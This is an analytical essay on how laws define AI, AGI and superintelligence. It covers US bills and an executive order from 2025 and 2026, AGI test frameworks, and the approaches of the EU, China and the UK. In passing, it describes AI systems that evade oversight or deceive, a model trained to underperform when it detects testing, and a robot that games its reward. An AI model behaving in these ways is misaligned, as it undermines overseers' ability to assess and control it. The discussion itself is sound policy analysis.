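Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that gives superintelligence a legal definition. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an AI is superintelligent if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
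- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses unprecedented risks to humanity.

Despite the name, a machine that only equals people can meet the second condition, so part of this definition describes what most people would call AGI.

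The bill's strict duties apply to anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. Releasing the system without complying would cost at least $1 million a day.

Superintelligence itself would trigger only studies and proposals. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI could reach that level and, if it seemed likely to, would propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Officials would have to forecast whether superintelligence was likely to arise, but would never have to certify that a particular machine is superintelligent.

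Officials would struggle to do so. They could test the first characteristic by giving a system long projects, although "long" might mean a day or a year. For the second, suppose they list 100 mental tasks, and a model does better than the average adult at 80 of them but better than the best specialists at only 30. The model matches human performance at "most" tasks when compared with the average adult but not when compared with the best specialists, and the bill doesn't specify which humans count. A different list could also change the result.

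The third characteristic is the vaguest, because the system only has to "potentially" have an ability that could "plausibly" defeat oversight. A programming agent that can edit its own software might qualify. But the reference to unprecedented risks to humanity could exclude almost any system, and no test measures such risks.

These gaps in the definition matter little while its consequence is a report to Congress. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis of the bill, finds only "a handful of small issues" and supports it mainly because it would build an institution that could keep track of advanced AI. If Congress later attached a penalty to the term, the definition would need much more work.

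### Superintelligence as a crime

A September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar does attach penalties. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, reuses the earlier bill's phrase about matching or exceeding human cognitive performance, but requires this only "across a broad range of domains or tasks" rather than "most". It no longer requires autonomy or self-modification. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

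The definition has therefore widened as the penalty has increased. A current chatbot that translates, writes software and answers exam questions as well as a typical graduate arguably already matches people across a broad range of tasks. Press reports made the bill sound narrower. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, and a prosecution could depend on whether a system must exceed that ability or only match it.

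The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The six traits it lists include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The best argument for this approach is that a ban that applies only once superintelligence exists comes too late to prevent it. Precursors are also more concrete than a level of intelligence. For example, experts can test a model's knowledge of nerve agents without first agreeing on what intelligence is. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill.

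But only parts of the list are concrete. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that one listed trait is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate such research. By that description, developing or even possessing a current frontier model would be illegal. The ban on deception could reach even further, because a program that bluffs at poker deceives its opponents. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors presumably don't intend so broad a ban, but a defendant facing prison would want the text to state that limit.

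Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who suspected that a new model might have a listed trait, and trained it anyway, could be guilty without wanting the model to have that trait. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it.

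### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

President Trump has given the word a third meaning. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A week earlier, Trump had told the UN that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". The order defines the new term as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in the 2020 statute (quoted in Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This definition doesn't require any level of intelligence. A spam filter that learned from labelled emails probably meets it, and would therefore be called Super Intelligence under the order.

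The order applies to new letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other texts that are not statutes. It does not alter existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, and only Congress can amend the statutory definition. An agency that had to assess a benefits algorithm in August still has to assess it, even if the agency now uses a different term for it.

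The order does invite legislation. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to submit wording for a federal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to existing references to AI. The proposals are likely to affect the 2020 act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws that authorise federal work on AI standards, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*.

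If Congress changed only the name, the law would cover the same systems as before. A new definition limited to the most capable models would be riskier, because laws that now cover ordinary AI could accidentally stop covering it. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, says Congress won't adopt the new name except for a frontier model at or near real superintelligence.

The immediate problem for lawyers is having two terms. Dickey warns that companies may see "SI" in federal documents while statutes, state laws, contracts and their own policies still use "AI", and that the terms may not always mean the same thing. For example, the budget office's 2025 memorandum uses the 2018 definition of AI, whereas the order ties SI to the 2020 definition. If officials replaced "AI" with "SI" in the memorandum without stating which definition they meant, agencies could not be sure whether its scope had changed.

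Agencies have used the terms inconsistently so far. Giella found a State Department page that describes an initiative as an effort on Super Intelligence and then refers to "AI" four times. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

The label could also affect private contracts. Suppose an insurance policy excludes damage caused by "superintelligence", and a federal customer's paperwork describes the insured company's photo-sorting program as Super Intelligence. A court would probably look at what the insurer and the company meant, and decide that the exclusion doesn't apply. But a careful lawyer would now define the word in the policy to avoid the argument.

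### Measuring AGI with tests made for people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory in psychology and adapts tests that psychologists use on people to measure them. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

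| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding and using information during a task) | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge fluently and without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
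| Hearing, including speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Developers have released much stronger models since, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its scores from this table. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that people can check by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time, rather than an automatic benchmark. This should keep the test from going out of date quickly, but two evaluators could reach different totals, which would be a problem in court.

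The psychological theory doesn't dictate the equal weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory to measure how general a system's abilities are, but gives half the weight to a single sensory and motor category. A system with perfect mental abilities and no body would score 100% under the first scheme and 50% under the second. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind. That is reasonable for a definition of intelligence, but a law about robots replacing warehouse workers would also need to cover physical abilities.

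*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against averaging the scores. An average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones, so a model that stored no new memories could still reach 90%.

As long as the threshold stays at 100%, the weights and the averaging don't affect which systems count as AGI, because a system must get full marks in every ability to reach it. But the hearing tests include keeping a musical beat, so a safety law that used this test for AGI would leave out a machine that outperformed every living scientist but could not follow a rhythm. Lowering the threshold to 90% would fix that, but the weights would then strongly affect which systems qualify.

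A deeper objection is to applying a theory of human intelligence to machines. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, so an examiner can infer a good deal about a person from a few tasks. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination that would be astonishing in a healthy adult. When abilities are this uneven, success on the sampled tasks is weaker evidence of ability on other tasks.

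Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that testing each ability separately exposed the gap in memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts it as another advantage that psychologists fixed the structure of the list before anyone applied it to AI, so a company can't quietly drop the abilities its product lacks. The paper also finds it unclear whether a system may rely on a person's prompts to show its abilities, and notes that the test does not cover autonomous action. An agency applying the Hawley-Blumenthal definition could therefore use the test only for the second characteristic, and would need other evidence for autonomy and escaping control.

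### Tests, panels and designation

Whether a legal test for AGI works depends partly on who wants to pass it. OpenAI would have gained from a finding of AGI under its old contract, so the risk was that it would prepare its models for the test. Under a ban, a developer gains from failing, which is much easier. It could leave out one ability, or train the model to do badly when it detects that it is being tested. Both bills contain some form of the words "can easily be modified to exhibit", which is a sensible safeguard because it covers models that developers have deliberately weakened. But evaluators would then have to try to restore the missing ability and estimate how easy that was.

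Supporters of tests can fairly reply that every alternative depends on somebody's opinion. A published list of tasks at least lets developers check their own models and outsiders challenge the results.

A panel makes sense where a list would give the wrong answer. Experts can notice that a failure at rhythm is irrelevant, or that a high score came from memorised answers. They can also weigh evidence about autonomy that no examination covers. Microsoft and OpenAI could agree in advance to accept a panel's verdict, just as companies accept arbitration. But a criminal defendant has made no such agreement, and must be able to tell from the law what it forbids. Experts also disagree too much to supply the missing standard. Researchers surveyed in late 2024 did not agree on whether language models were intelligent, so the verdict could depend on who sat on the panel.

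A regulator that designates particular models, as in the EU, solves the problem of notice, because it tells developers directly that the law covers their models. But supporters of a ban have a strong argument that designation would come too late for a superintelligent system, which would already exist and might be able to resist later orders.

Approval before development avoids some of that delay. The Sanders-Casar bill would also require companies to submit their plans to a new federal department before they develop advanced AI, and to get its approval before public release. Officials could ask about the precursor traits when reviewing the plans, and demand tests during training. They could refuse a dangerous project without proving that it would produce superintelligence. The prison sentence could then apply to building an advanced model without permission, which a prosecutor can prove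 from records. Congress would still need a measurable threshold, such as training compute, to determine who needs permission.

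## The definitions compared, and proposals to improve or drop them

The table below applies the main definitions to six systems. Because some definitions depend on what a system is for, each system has a fixed use:

- **Spreadsheet:** A formula ranks job applicants, using weights that a manager chose, and the firm rejects the lowest without looking further.
- **Benefits rule:** A program stops a payment when someone's recorded income passes a limit. Officials wrote all of it.
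- **Scorecard:** A bank refuses loans on a score from a logistic regression. People chose its inputs, and a computer fitted the weights.
- **Chess program:** It searches a fixed number of moves ahead and scores positions by criteria that programmers wrote.
- **Weather model:** It calculates public forecasts from the equations of physics, without machine learning.
- **Chatbot:** It answers the public's questions on any subject, and its language model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

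"In" means the system meets the definition, regardless of who runs it or whether any legal duty follows. "Disputed" means reasonable readings of the definition give different answers.

| Definition | Spreadsheet | Benefits rule | Scorecard | Chess program | Weather model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, 2018, and South Korea's act | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | In |
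| White House budget office's reading of the defence act, 2025 | Out | Out | In | Out | Out | In |
| OECD, 2019 | In | In | In | In | In | Disputed |
| US AI initiative act, 2020 | Disputed | Disputed | In | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| OECD, 2023, and Colorado's 2024 act | Disputed | Disputed | In | Disputed | Disputed | In |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Out | Out | Disputed | Out | Out | In |
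| US Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2019 bill | In | In | In | Out | Disputed | Disputed |
| California's rule on decision tools, 2025 | In | In | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Training compute above 10^26 | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Sanders-Casar superintelligence bill, 2026 | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Disputed |

No system has the same entry in every row. Even the chatbot falls outside California's rule, because in this use it makes no decisions about anyone.

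None of these definitions depends on how many people a system affects. The spreadsheet and the benefits rule have identical columns because people wrote the rules of both, yet the spreadsheet might affect twenty applicants and the benefits rule half a million households.

The first six rows define AI or AI systems. Of these, only the OECD's 2019 text clearly covers the benefits rule, and it also covers the chess program and the weather model. To cover the benefits rule without the chess program, a drafter has to base the definition on decisions about people, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act and California's rule do.

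The definitions based on likeness to humans clearly classify only the chatbot, while the OECD's 2019 definition clearly classifies everything else.

The budget office's reading, California's rule and the compute threshold are the three rows with no disputed entries, but they agree with one another only about the chess program and the weather model. A precise definition can still be wrong for a particular law. A compute threshold would be useless in a law on lending, as would California's test in a law on biological weapons. California's rule is also less clear in practice than its row suggests, because the examples assume that nobody reviews the results.

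### Naming the cause of the risk

Schuett would leave the term AI out of the scope definition and instead name whatever causes the risk, which may be how developers built a system, what people use it for, or what it can do.

Reinforcement learning is one risky technique. A cleaning robot rewarded only for speed may break things or find a way to earn the reward without cleaning. Risky uses include face recognition and self-driving cars. An industry standard already describes six levels of automation for self-driving cars. Risky capabilities include moving physical objects and making decisions without a person. A virtual assistant that can buy things needs more regulation than one that only remembers birthdays.

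Schuett accepts that none of these is enough by itself. For example, industrial robots and vending machines can both move objects, but only the robots are likely to hurt someone. Schuett therefore recommends combining these criteria, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Supervised learning means learning from examples that come with the right answer.

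This approach would settle several of the disputed entries in the table. A law on systems that decide loan applications without human involvement would cover the scorecard, and no court would have to ask whether logistic regression infers anything. It would clearly exclude the chess program and the weather model. A similar law on welfare payments would cover the benefits rule.

Adding a technique to the definition can undo this. If the welfare law covered only supervised learning, it would again exclude the benefits rule. Schuett thinks techniques should matter in hiring too, because a recruiting system based on simple statistics would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning. But logistic regression is both a simple statistical method and a form of supervised learning, so lawyers would again argue over which systems the law covers. It seems better to name techniques only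 when the risk is specific to them, as when a system exploits loopholes in its reward.

Schuett saw the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act as close to this approach. In that draft the term AI was an "empty shell", because a list of techniques combined with a list of high-risk uses determined the real scope. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so its scope depends more on the general definition.

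The main drawback of lists is that they become outdated. Schuett says we don't know whether today's techniques will still be used in future, and expects new uses to appear. The EU had to add bans on sexual deepfakes in 2026, two years after it adopted its list of prohibited uses.

Lists of uses also work badly for the chatbot, which has no single use. For AGI, Schuett suggests regulating capabilities that could lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, defined as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, this definition might include a spam filter that keeps learning from its mistakes, so capabilities can be as hard to define as intelligence.

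### Regulating conduct

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that there is a right definition of robots or AI. They want laws to "regulate verbs, not nouns" wherever possible. For example, a pedestrian needs protection from dangerous driving whether or not the law classes the car as a robot.

Casey and Lemley give examples of the problems nouns can cause. California tried to regulate social media bots, but defined "bot" so broadly that a person might count as one just for carrying a smartphone. Federal vehicle safety standards were written on the assumption that only humans drive, which could keep machines off the road even if they turn out to be the safest drivers.

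When a law has to distinguish robots from other things, Casey and Lemley propose that courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a fixed definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and treat it as temporary.

Nicholas Garcia reaches a similar view in the closing chapter of Cavello and colleagues' handbook. Garcia argues that AI often makes old harms, such as discrimination and unsafe products, larger or harder to see, but rarely creates new ones. A law against the harm should therefore last longer than a law about the tool. Garcia also sees the constant trouble with definitions as a sign that "AI" is not a stable category. Drafters already rely on companion terms such as "consequential decision", and these may sometimes be enough without a definition of AI.

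Conduct rules handle the benefits rule well. A law that forbids an agency from claiming a debt it cannot prove applies whether the agency uses a neural network, a spreadsheet or a clerk working by hand. A ban on discrimination in lending covers the scorecard in the same way.

However, a law that never mentions AI can still make assumptions about technology. The vehicle standards presumed a human driver. Garcia cites early American telecommunications law, which Congress wrote with voice calls in mind, so officials later struggled to classify data networks. Leaving out a definition of AI removes one source of error, but drafters still have to ask how the rule would apply if a machine did the work.

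The larger problem is that conduct rules usually take effect after someone has suffered harm, noticed it and complained. Australian law already forbade what Robodebt did, but the scheme still ran for four years. A rejected borrower may never learn that a score was biased. If an advanced model causes a catastrophe, no lawsuit can undo it.

Legislators can also require conduct in advance, such as testing for bias before use. But then they have to specify what a bank must test, which could be its scorecard, all of its spreadsheets, or the habits of its loan officers. The law therefore still has to name what it covers, though it could say "any procedure that scores loan applicants" instead of "AI".

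Leaving the courts to decide what counts as artificial intelligence is also slow. Eight years after Congress enacted the defence act's definition, judges have hardly interpreted it. A company that must decide this month whether to test its software can't wait for a ruling. Regulators are faster, but in the United States they need clear authority from Congress to make binding definitions.

### A scorecard for definitions

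*How VADER is your AI?* tries to improve definitions instead of avoiding them. VADER stands for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation". The framework has seven criteria, some of them modelled on successful data protection laws such as the GDPR. According to *How VADER is your AI?*, a definition poses a "critical risk" if it does any of the following:

- It favours or harms particular sectors of the market.
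- It covers work from outside computing, such as mathematics or mechanical engineering.
- It covers computing that is not AI.

A definition needs revision if it has any of these less serious faults:

- It names technologies that may become obsolete.
- It uses ambiguous technical terms.
- It uses subjective terms, such as comparisons with human thought.
- It leaves out some AI techniques.

A definition is appropriate for regulation if it has none of the seven faults. To find the faults, a drafter checks the definition against examples from AI, other computing and other fields. For instance, the OECD's 2019 definition fails because it covers thermostats and the mechanical governor of a steam engine.

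The framework's developers applied it to seven definitions, and none was appropriate.

| Definition | Main faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Covers engineering devices and ordinary software, and omits generative AI | Critical risk |
| OECD, 2023 | Equally broad, but includes generative AI | Critical risk |
| US executive order, 2023 | Repeats the OECD's 2019 faults, and its terms "computational" and "statistical" are too broad | Critical risk |
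| US Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2023 version | Covers statistics and data processing in general | Critical risk |
| European Commission's draft AI Act, 2021 | Lists statistics, search and optimisation without limits | Critical risk or revision needed |
| UK private member's bill, 2023 | Very broad, and refers to "cognitive abilities" | Critical risk |
| Brazilian Senate bill, 2023 | Omits generative AI and search methods | Revision needed |

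The EU draft's score is uncertain because the paper's discussion gives it the worst score, while the summary table gives it a milder one.

For most of these definitions, the paper recommends adding or correcting a list of techniques that only AI systems use. The law would then probably not cover the benefits rule or the weather model compared above. It would probably cover the chess program, even though the game is harmless, because the paper treats search guided by rules of thumb as AI. The scorecard would probably be excluded even though it refuses people loans, because it uses logistic regression, and the paper would keep out statistical methods that assume a particular form for the data.

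The framework measures how well a definition matches AI as an academic field, not how well it covers the systems that hurt people. The Algorithmic Accountability Act gets the worst score for covering software that is not AI, but B Cavello explains in the handbook that its drafters wanted to cover such software, including spreadsheets used for important decisions.

A list of techniques could also become obsolete, which is a fault under the framework. The set of examples is more useful. A drafter who checks a draft against fifty known systems will find many that it covers by accident, provided they include simple systems that have done harm.

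### A broad definition with narrower duties

O'Shaughnessy recommends that in some fields, legislators adopt a broad definition based on likeness to humans and regulators write precise definitions for particular problems. Regulators can discuss the details with companies and update their rules faster than a legislature can. Where precision is unnecessary, O'Shaughnessy would leave AI undefined, as UNESCO did in an influential document on AI.

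This approach makes the disputes in the first six rows much less important. A statute that covered all six systems would impose no duties for the chess program or the weather model, but it would for the scorecard and the benefits rule, because lending and welfare are on the list of risky uses.

The EU already has such a list, but it applies only to software that meets the Act's narrower definition. The law firm Linklaters calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep", because its heavy duties apply to a few narrow categories. Those categories already limit the reach of these duties more than the definition does, so there is a good argument for broadening the definition. The EU could then regulate credit scoring without first deciding what counts as inference.

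A broader definition would cover the spreadsheet too, so a shop with twenty applicants could owe the same duties as a company that sells hiring software across Europe. The main drawback of broad definitions is the expense for small firms, which have to pay a lawyer to find out which duties apply and perhaps an auditor to meet them.

In Colorado, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups objected that the 2024 act was too broad and would burden smaller developers. The act already placed lighter duties on firms with fewer than 50 employees that used a system without training it on their own data, but this did not satisfy the critics.

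One remedy would be to base the heavier duties on how many people a system affects. For example, a bias audit might be required only for tools that assess more than 1,000 applicants a year, whatever technique they use. This would exempt the shop but not the welfare agency. The threshold would miss small employers that discriminate, so ordinary conduct rules would still have to apply below it.

A broad statute can also take effect before regulators have narrowed it, leaving companies unsure what it covers in the meantime. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Commission did not publish draft guidance on the high-risk categories until May 2026.

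### China's rules by type of service

China has regulated AI mainly one type of service at a time, with a separate scope for each set of rules.

| In force since | What the rules cover | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithms that recommend, rank or filter information for users | Let users switch off personalised recommendations, and do not use their data to charge them unfair prices |
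| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", meaning synthetic text, images, sound and video | Verify users' identities, and label content that could mislead people |
| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data, and prevent forbidden content |
| September 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | Add labels that people can notice and others that software can read |

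An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article on AI. The article mostly covers research support, ethical standards and risk monitoring, and doesn't replace the separate rules.

The provider of an app that recommends videos can usually tell that the first set of rules applies without asking whether the app's ranking formula is intelligent. The chatbot is clearly covered because it generates text for the public. Neither the chess program nor the weather model is covered.

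China's service rules are a poor fit for the scorecard and the benefits rule, but its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers automated decisions about people whatever technique the software uses. People can refuse a decision that significantly affects them if it was made by automated means alone. Together, the service rules and this law cover more of the examples in the table than either would alone.

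Rules written for particular services leave gaps. The generative AI rules don't apply to a system that a company develops and uses only internally, even if managers use it to assess staff. A new type of product may also need a new set of rules. In December 2025, regulators published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, long after such apps had become popular.

The rules also overlap, so an app that generates videos and recommends them to users must follow several sets at once. The scope of the rules reflects the state's priorities, since services that could influence public opinion must undergo security assessments and register their algorithms. A country more worried about unfair dismissal than about political speech would need to regulate different services.

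### The UK's reliance on existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, the UK government chose to rely on existing regulators. It described AI by two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, but left each regulator to interpret them in its own field. It asked all of them to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and a way to contest harmful decisions.

Most of the binding rules come from older law. The financial regulator can examine how a bank lends whether or not its scorecard counts as AI. Data protection law covers significant decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, so it can apply to the benefits rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows such decisions in more circumstances but still requires safeguards, such as a chance to contest the result. The chess program and the weather model need no regulatory attention.

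The chatbot is a harder case because its risks span several regulators' fields. One regulator may deal with its use of personal data and another with illegal content, but neither is responsible for checking whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. The government acknowledged this gap in July 2024, when it said it would seek binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models.

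Even the older systems can fall into gaps in regulation. Hiring has no regulator of its own in the UK, so a rejected applicant may have to bring a discrimination claim without knowing how the employer's software works. A regulator can also cause the problem, as when Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, designed the algorithm that produced the disputed grades of 2020.
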